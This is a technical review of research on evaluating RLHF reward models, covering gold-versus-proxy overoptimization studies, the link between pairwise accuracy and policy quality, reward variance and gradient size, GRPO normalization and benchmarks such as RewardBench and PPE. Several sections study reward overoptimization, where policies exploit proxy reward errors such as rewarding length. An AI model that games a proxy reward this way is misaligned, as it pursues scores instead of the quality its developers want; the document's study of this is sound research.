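*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the design with current models, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It also explains why the gold reward at first grows with $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of $N$ responses is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence of best-of-$N$ is close to $\log N$. The number of comparisons also limits the gain. Because $M$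 comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, no policy in this theoretical model can gain more than about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations, however strongly it is optimized.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the peak gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. This implies that extra data helps less and less, since increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The pattern held even when label noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fit about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They simulated optimization by selecting or reweighting sampled responses and didn't train any policies.

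### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the gold-reward design to test the accuracy metric itself. They combined eight public preference datasets into about 112,000 comparisons and trained ten reward models, all from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs.

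The starting policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team optimized it against each reward model using best-of-N with 1,280 draws, and separately using PPO without a KL penalty. The prompts came from RewardBench, a public benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. They measured how much of the possible improvement each proxy delivered:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\mathrm{proxy}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{J(\pi_{\mathrm{gold}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

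where $J$ is the expected gold reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{gold}}$ is the policy optimized directly against the gold reward model. A value of 1 means that the proxy was as useful as the gold model, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse.

| Relation between accuracy and policy quality | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
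| Kendall rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.66 means that ranking two proxies by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by policy quality in about 83% of comparisons, while 0.47 means about 73%. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the most accurate proxy produces the best policy, 1/2 if it produces the second best, and so on. Choosing one of nine proxies at random would give an average reciprocal rank of 0.31.

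A correlation of 0.75 is fairly strong by most standards, although Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and stress that proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The study's design probably strengthened the correlation. The ten reward models shared a starting model and most of their labels, so they differed more in how many errors they made than in what kind. The effective sample is also smaller than 90, because all 90 pairs come from the same ten reward models.

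Their additional experiments support this reading. The correlation was much lower among reward models trained on different portions of the data than among reward models of different sizes. Wen and colleagues suggest that the first group may have been too similar in accuracy. They also found that public reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to give better results on MT-Bench, a set of test questions whose answers are graded by a language model, but results again differed widely between reward models of similar accuracy.

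The PPO figures are less certain than the table suggests. When the team varied the KL penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 at 0.05 and 0.63 at 0.1. The main experiment, which also used no penalty, gave 0.61. These two results for the same setting differ by 0.13, so the apparent benefit of a moderate penalty may be partly noise.

### The choice of test prompts and responses

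A reward model's accuracy depends on the test. Wen and colleagues found that under best-of-N, accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with policy quality on math, while accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with it. Under PPO, measuring accuracy and policy quality on the same category of prompts didn't reliably strengthen the correlation, which was just 0.15 for math. They suspect that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO training. Rewording the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation under PPO but had less effect under best-of-N.

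The evidence was mixed on whether a test works better when its responses come from the policy that developers plan to train. With responses from Llama-3-8B itself, the correlation was 0.64 for best-of-N, lower than the 0.75 with RewardBench's original responses. For PPO, it was 0.65, slightly higher than the original 0.61.

The quality of the responses mattered more. The most predictive tests compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-N, and very good responses with middling ones for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO pushes the policy further toward responses that the gold reward model ranks highly, so the proxy's mistakes about good responses matter more. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly criticizes comparing only the average proxy and gold rewards, because this misses disagreements about high-scoring responses.

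Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the number of annotator comparisons was fixed, more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N but not significantly for PPO. Wen and colleagues also tested calibration error, which measures whether the reward model's confidence matches how often it is right. It had almost no relation to policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

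Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) later found an even larger effect of test design in mathematics. Their paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 public reward models. In math they could check whether the policy's final answers were correct, so they didn't need a gold reward model. They measured how far each reward model's best-of-N curve departed from the curve for correctness, and examined which accuracy tests predicted this gap.

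| Correct responses in the test | Incorrect responses in the test | Share of variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | From GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 |
| Human solutions rewritten by GPT-4o | From GPT-4 before preference training | 0.18 |
| Human solutions rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

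These figures are for one of the two policies, and the other showed the same pattern. The first row is the design that RewardBench uses for math. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the style and length of the correct responses without checking the math. Kim and colleagues caution against designing tests only to predict this gap, because the tests that predicted it best were not the best at predicting PPO results.

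### What accuracy would mean if errors were random

Wen and colleagues also asked what relationship between accuracy and policy quality one should expect in theory. They used a simple case called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Only part of the predicted gain is then real, and Gao and colleagues show that this share equals

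$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})} = \rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true reward.

Accuracy depends on the same correlation. For two random responses, the difference in true reward and the difference in predicted reward are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and they have the same sign with probability

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = \sin\big(\pi(\mathrm{Acc} - \tfrac12)\big).$$

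Wen and colleagues write accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but this formula gives the same result. The formula also gives the true gain from best-of-N, which for any N is $\rho$ times the gain from selecting with the true rewards.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the predicted gain that is real | Share of the possible best-of-N gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
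| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If all errors were of this kind, a more accurate reward model would always give a better policy, and more optimization would never lower the true reward. In the experiments, however, some pairs of proxy and gold reward models fell well away from the predicted curve. When the gold model was trained with no flipped labels, Wen and colleagues saw almost no decline in gold reward under strong optimization. When it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold reward fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case.

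Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and continue to do so after it stops being useful. Pairwise accuracy on ordinary responses would not reveal this problem.

### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They used QA-Feedback, a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models, all based on the language model Longformer, scored answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by saving each reward model at different points in its training. They then used PPO to train three sizes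 of the older language model T5, and scored the resulting policies with another set of reward models.

| | Accuracy of the reward models used for training | Accuracy of the reward model used as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

On all three tasks, policies of all three sizes scored highest when trained with moderately accurate reward models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led the policies to overfit. They also observed that on relevance and completeness, the reward models used to train the best policies gave more variable scores.

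There is little evidence for a general rule. The largest T5 model in the study has about 770 million parameters, roughly a tenth of the size of the policy that Wen and colleagues trained. Chen and colleagues list their use of one dataset, T5 models and one reward model architecture as limitations. The relevance and factuality models also sort text into good and bad and give a fixed reward for each, so their accuracy is the share of correct classifications rather than of correctly ordered pairs. No factuality model had an accuracy below 64%, even though some were trained for only two steps, probably because one label was more common than the other and not because of anything the models had learned.

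The way the team selected the best results is a bigger problem. They evaluated policies from many reward model checkpoints at regular intervals, then plotted the best results as three-dimensional surfaces. Their settings list a single random seed, so we can't tell how much the results would change if they repeated the training. If accuracy had no relation to policy quality, then with ten checkpoints, the best policy would come from one other than the most accurate nine times out of ten. This would often happen even if accuracy did help. In the PPO experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy correlated with policy quality at 0.61, but the policy from the most accurate proxy had a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.52.

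The judges are another weakness. Each was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best reward model used for training, and two were wrong about 30% of the time. When such a judge prefers the policy from a less accurate reward model, that policy may be better, or the judge may be mistaken. It is unclear which policies any bias would favor. If the judges made the same errors as the most accurate checkpoints, they should have favored the policies trained with those checkpoints, but the team found the opposite. Human ratings of a few hundred answers would have helped to show which policies were better.

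Later research supports part of the claim. Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave responses very similar scores, and it produced a worse policy than less accurate reward models did. Low reward variance is therefore one explanation for why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. But nobody has shown that moderate accuracy is itself an advantage.

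### Accuracy among public reward models

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports the most direct recent test. It uses 13 public reward models that differ in developer, size and training data, so they are closer to a developer's real options than ten copies of one model with different label noise. The team trained four starting policies on each reward model, with three runs per combination, and used the score from another public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They measured accuracy on the training prompts. The table shows five of the reward models and how much the gold reward rose for each starting policy.

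| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 86.4% | 0.278 | 0.376 | 0.236 | 2.187 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85.0% | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 | 2.257 |
| internlm2-1_8b-reward | 82.8% | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.0% | 0.268 | 0.348 | 0.212 | 2.113 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

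Across all 13 reward models, the Spearman correlations between accuracy and the rise in gold reward are 0.14, −0.11, −0.21 and 0.34 for the four starting policies, in column order. The least accurate reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, produced a better policy than the most accurate one in three of the four cases. The reward model in the third row produced the best of the 13 policies trained from OLMo-2-1B but the worst from each of the other three starting policies, so no single accuracy figure could have predicted both outcomes. Two of those three worst policies ended up far below their starting point.

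These correlations are low partly because the accuracies all lie between 78% and 86%, and a narrow range makes any relationship harder to see. Choosing by accuracy also sacrificed less policy quality than the correlations suggest. With the most accurate reward model, the policy's gain was 26%, 18%, 16% and 3% below the largest available in the four cases, and the second most accurate model produced the best policy in three of them. So the results don't support a preference for moderate accuracy either.

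When the team measured accuracy on the prompts of RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, the correlations with policy quality were negative. The accuracies ranged from 39% to 74%, so a narrow range can't explain this result. The most accurate reward model on that test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, produced one of the four weakest policies from every starting point. The benchmark's own paper, *RewardBench 2* (2025), includes a group of eight reward models that scored from 55.5 to 68.5, but their PPO policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

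## Why can a less accurate reward model train a better policy?

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but most RLHF training also depends on the gaps between them. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the policy improves very slowly. When training is limited, a less accurate reward model with wider gaps can then produce a better policy. Razin and colleagues proved this and showed it in experiments. But the effect depends on the training algorithm, and wide gaps alone are a poor reason to choose a reward model.

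### Reward variance and the size of the gradient

For a given prompt, reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the current policy gives:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a large difference in reward between two responses has little effect if the policy almost never generates one of them.

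PPO and GRPO are both policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected score fastest. That direction is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - \bar r(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Each response becomes more or less likely in proportion to how far its score lies above or below the average. If all the likely responses have almost the same score, every term is close to zero. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of the gradient is at most

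$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\|^2}.$$

The second factor doesn't involve the reward model. So when the variance is low the gradient is small, even if much better responses exist.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) identified this problem and proved a similar bound, which also covers PPO. In three of the seven text-generation datasets examined, many prompts had almost no spread in reward and a poor average reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved the responses to them.

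A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. The later paper by Razin and colleagues rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. Let $V_0$ be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$\frac{c}{V_0^{1/3}},$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the policy's architecture. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The theorem doesn't promise that high variance makes training fast. It also applies to any reward function, including the negative of the true reward, so a reward model with low variance can't quickly make the policy worse either.

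### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

Suppose the starting policy gives four responses with equal probability, and its expected true reward is 0.5. Each response has its own logit, an adjustable number that makes the response more likely as it rises. Each update adds $10\,\pi(y)\,(\hat r(y) - \bar r)$ to the logit of response $y$, with no KL penalty. Model C ranks all four responses correctly, but its scores for them are very close together. Model D ranks the best response first and puts the other three in reverse order.

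| | True reward | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Response 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Response 3 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Response 4 | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| **Pairwise accuracy** | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **Reward variance at the start** | 0.13 | 0.0005 | 0.14 |
| **Expected true reward after 1 update** | 0.783 | 0.520 | 0.766 |
| **After 2 updates** | 0.943 | 0.540 | 0.962 |
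| **After 5 updates** | 0.984 | 0.600 | 0.986 |

Model D is no more accurate than chance, yet after five updates the policy trained with it is almost perfect, while the policy trained with model C has barely improved. The policy trained with model D also overtakes the one trained on the true rewards. This is because response 2 has a true reward slightly above the starting average, so training on the true rewards makes it more likely at first, whereas training with model D makes it less likely right away.

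Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement. If the starting policy gives some sufficiently good response often enough, there is also an almost completely inaccurate reward model that produces the same improvement quickly. With 1,000 possible responses, the second model's accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. It scores one good response at 1 and all the others near zero, mostly in the wrong order. There are both fast and slow reward models at almost every level of accuracy, so the researchers don't claim that accuracy is harmful.

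### Why the starting policy matters

The same reward model can produce high reward variance for one policy and low variance for another. Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses. The first reward model scores the first response 1 and every other response −1, while the second reward model scores only the second response 1 and the rest −1. If a policy gives a response with probability $p$, the variance under the reward model that scores it 1 is $4p(1-p)$. A policy that gives the first response 20% of the time and the second one time in a million has a variance of 0.64 under the first reward model and 0.000004 under the second. If another policy has these two probabilities swapped, its variances are swapped too.

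Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that the best reward model for one starting policy can be arbitrarily slow to improve another, even when both policies start with the same expected true reward. So no ranking of reward models by a single number can be right for every policy. A benchmark's ranking could still be right on average, or for policies similar to the one a developer plans to train.

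### Experiments with six reward models

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues started from Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward model and took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that also contains responses from other language models. They compared six reward models. They trained five of them on pairs of responses, varying the share of prompts whose pairs were generated by the starting policy from 0% to 100% and using UltraFeedback's responses for the rest. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, so it ranked every pair correctly but had very low reward variance on those prompts.

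The team trained policies on 8,284 prompts with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a policy gradient method that compares each response's score with the scores of the other responses to the same prompt. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide the difference by the scores' standard deviation.

| | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
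| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken gold model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. The published rank correlations imply that, after one epoch, the reward model with 50% of the policy's own pairs had produced the largest rise, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%, then the shrunken gold model, and finally the model with 0%.

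For the first couple of epochs (two epochs make one pass through the prompts in this setup), training on the best reward model also raised the true reward faster than training on the gold model itself. The advantage was larger in a variant with the smaller Pythia-1B, where the five trained reward models had reward variances of 0.69 to 0.76 and the gold model had 0.32.

Before measuring these variances, the team rescaled every reward model so that its scores had a standard deviation of 1 over a sample of 500 prompts with ten responses each. The reported variance is therefore roughly the share of the total variation that lies between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, that share was only about a quarter. The rest came from differences between prompts, which don't affect which policy is best.

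The evidence that variance predicts the rise in true reward is weaker outside the main experiment. The table shows Pearson correlations with the rise after one epoch.

| Starting policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
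| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

(The accuracy in the last column is the average over both sets of responses.) Each figure is based on only six reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. In the main experiment, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the other five models in the same order, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. It does show that shrinking the scores on half the prompts slows training, but not that variance accounts for the differences between reward models trained in the ordinary way.

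In the main experiment, variance correlated even more strongly (0.98) with the rise in the score used for training. This is partly because the same improvement in ranking gives a larger numerical rise when the scores for each prompt are more spread out.

### Experiments with public reward models

Razin and colleagues also trained six starting policies with four public reward models. The table shows the rise in gold reward after two epochs of RLOO, with the reward models ordered by RewardBench score.

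| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
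| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |

The best reward model changes with the starting policy, although several of the differences are within the variation between runs. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the most accurate on UltraFeedback's responses, at 86%, but produced the best policy only once. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which has the highest RewardBench score, produced the best policy four times out of six, so RewardBench would have been a reasonable guide here.

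Reward variance was a poor guide to which of the four reward models would train the best policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six starting policies and the largest rise in its own score, but the smallest rise in gold reward for four of them. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own responses, at 64% to 68%, compared with 70% to 76% for the others. Across the four reward models, the rise in gold reward had a zero or negative rank correlation with variance for every starting policy, and a positive one with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Four reward models are too few for a general conclusion, and RM-Gemma-2B accounts for much of the pattern, but the results suggest that accuracy matters more once variance is reasonably high.

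### Can rescaling solve the problem?

Multiplying every score by a constant $k$ multiplies the variance by $k^2$. In the example with four responses, multiplying model C's scores by 17 gives an expected true reward of 0.788 after one update, slightly more than an update on the true rewards gives. Multiplying all scores by a single constant greater than 1 is equivalent to using a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty.

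Rescaling the reward helps less in practice. Training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, so rescaling also amplifies the noise in the estimate. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling didn't change their results. Multiplying every reward by the same constant also can't help if the variance is low on only some prompts. Adam, the usual optimizer, has the same limitation. It adjusts the size of each update automatically, but Razin, Zhou and colleagues point out that it does this for a whole batch of prompts, so those with low variance still contribute little compared with the rest.

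GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's group of scores, which would undo the thousandfold shrinking in the main experiment. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets this division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. In standard GRPO, where the KL penalty is a separate term, the shrunken gold model would produce almost the same updates as the original. The most striking demonstration of the variance effect therefore applies only to algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation.

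GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can amplify noise in the reward model's scores. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the real differences between responses have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.1 on another. Noise makes up 1% of the variance on the first prompt and half on the second, but after the division both prompts affect the policy equally strongly. Low reward variance therefore makes GRPO's updates noisy instead of slow. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In experiments with a reward model fitted to comparisons, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the responses. Removing it made little difference when the rewards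 were sparse and noise-free.

Razin and colleagues repeated part of their public reward model experiment with GRPO, using two responses per prompt. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which with two responses removes the size of the gap between them, so apart from the KL penalty only which response scores higher matters. The best reward model still differed between starting policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B had been clearly the best for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B under RLOO. Under GRPO it had the smallest rise of the four reward models, though all four were close.

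Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, tried to speed up GRPO by adjusting the scores in each group. Their method maximizes the variance of the scores without changing their average or reversing the order of any two responses. For example, with equally likely responses and scores limited to between 0 and 1, it turns 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 into 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. With a Pythia policy and two public reward models, the gold reward, averaged over four runs, rose faster than under ordinary GRPO.

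Yang and colleagues attribute this to higher variance, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which removes any increase in scale and leaves only the change in the relative gaps between scores. In the example, GRPO's values for the four responses go from 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07 to 0.94, 0.94, −0.47 and −1.41, so training now reinforces the second response as strongly as the first. Yang and colleagues' results are better evidence that the relative gaps matter than that the variance of the scores does.

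*GOPO* (2026) discards the gaps between scores and trains on the ranks within each group. On a summarization task with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, it reached GRPO's final validation reward at step 100, before GRPO had finished. A GOPO policy from earlier in training won 52% of comparisons with GRPO's final policy. Like accuracy, methods of this kind depend only on the order of the scores.

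Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. In the example with four responses, best-of-2 sampling gives an expected true reward of 0.70 with model C, the same as with the true rewards, but only 0.55 with model D, even though model D is better for training.

### What happens later in training

High variance at the start doesn't guarantee that training will stay fast. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyzes a case in which the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. A response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. Suppose the mediocre response has a probability of 50%, the best has 1%, and the others share the remaining 49%. The average reward is then −0.08, which gives the mediocre response an advantage of 0.88 and the best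 an advantage of 1.08. Because the mediocre response is so much more probable, its logit grows about 41 times as fast as the best one's. The policy soon gives the mediocre response almost every time, so the variance falls close to zero and progress nearly stops.

A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1 avoids this delay. The time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Yet the true rewards have higher variance at the start, so choosing the option with the higher initial variance would favor the slower one. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy in which raising one response's logit doesn't affect the others. Without that simplification, learning the mediocre response can help the policy learn the best one if the two are similar.

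The same paper found a related effect in training the language model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both.

A less accurate reward model can also lose its early lead. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, the true reward under the less accurate reward models leveled off sooner than under the gold model, and sometimes fell. This was especially likely with reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but not on the policy's own. More accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. Their advantage therefore grows as training continues, so a less accurate reward model with high variance is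 most useful when training stops early.

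## Which other measurements predict policy quality?

Current benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well, but for PPO they mainly help to rule out very poor reward models. In one experiment where people judged the trained policies, plain accuracy on human comparisons was the best predictor of policy quality, but the experiment covered only nine reward models. Other metrics compare a reward model with the true reward and ignore differences that can't affect the best policy. They avoid some of the faults of mean squared error (MSE), but the evidence for them comes from small simulated environments, not from language models.

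### Nine policies judged by people

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and tests which of its metrics predict people's opinions of trained policies. PPE's human preference data consist of 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, read responses from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The votes came from 6,120 people and cover 20 models.

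PPE's correctness data consist of 2,555 prompts from tests of general knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following, along with 32 responses to each prompt from a single language model. A program can check whether each response is correct. The team dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, to avoid lucky guesses and easy questions.

| Data | Metric | What it measures |
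|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Accuracy | How often the reward model agrees with the voter, leaving out ties |
| | Spearman and Kendall correlations (two metrics) | Whether it ranks the 20 language models in the same order as the voters |
| | Row-wise Pearson correlation | Whether it gives each language model similar win rates against the others |
| | Separability, confidence agreement and Brier score (three metrics) | Whether it is suitably confident about which language model is better |
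| Correctness | Accuracy | How often it scores a correct response above an incorrect one |
| | Area under the ROC curve | How well its scores separate correct from incorrect responses at every possible threshold |
| | Maximum score | The best result of best-of-K sampling for any K up to 32 |
| | End score | The result at K = 32 |
| | Error | The average squared gap between the selected response and the best one available |

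To test these 12 metrics, the team used nine popular reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model wrote 16 responses and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response was labeled preferred, and the response at a randomly drawn rank was labeled rejected. The team trained each version on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without sampling new responses during training. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models.

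The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B did best, with an Arena score of 1216. The lowest-scoring policy got 1172. On the usual Elo scale, that 44-point gap means the best policy would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the starting model's 1178, though within the margin of error. One of these four was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model in the test.

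Accuracy on the human comparisons was the best predictor of these scores. Frick and colleagues put their benchmark's correlation with the Arena results at 0.77. The correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompts instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness during training. The correctness metrics predicted the Arena results less well, and math was the most useful subject among them. InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the correct program in only 44% of coding pairs, worse than chance, yet it produced the third-best policy.

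The Spearman and Kendall correlations were almost unrelated to the votes. Frick and colleagues suggest that these metrics are too coarse because they average over many responses. A reward model can learn which language models usually write better responses without being able to identify the better of two responses to a given prompt. During training, all the responses come from one policy, so only the ability to compare individual responses helps.

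Scores on the most widely used benchmark, from *RewardBench* (2024), correlated negatively with the votes. The team had chosen reward models that already did well on that benchmark, so the correlation doesn't show that a high score is harmful. It may also reflect developers tuning their reward models to the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* gives another reason to suspect such tuning, because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those its own team had trained.

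With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also examined more than 70 combinations of metric and prompt category, so the best results are probably partly due to chance. A single reward model can also change a correlation substantially. Based on the published figures, the correlation between average accuracy on the correctness data and Arena score is about 0.60, but it falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

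The training method probably favored accuracy as well. The reward model was used in DPO only to choose which responses to compare, so the size of the gaps between scores had no effect, and reward variance couldn't matter as it does in PPO. Frick and colleagues warn that their results apply to one starting model and one algorithm, and that metrics such as the end score may be more useful where overoptimization is a greater risk.

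### Different answers for best-of-N and PPO

*RewardBench 2* tests its benchmark against best-of-N and PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic and ties. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. Outside the ties category, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest score. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two responses to choose from.

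The ties category contains questions with several good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one. It gets further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. This is one of the few benchmark scores that depend on the size of the gaps between answers' scores as well as their order.

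For best-of-N, the team had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on example responses but not on preferences. Average results on seven public tests of math, coding, knowledge and other skills correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. This is strong evidence, but only for a policy with plenty of room to improve. The team also tried stronger language models but excluded them because so many of their responses were already correct that the choice of reward model made little difference.

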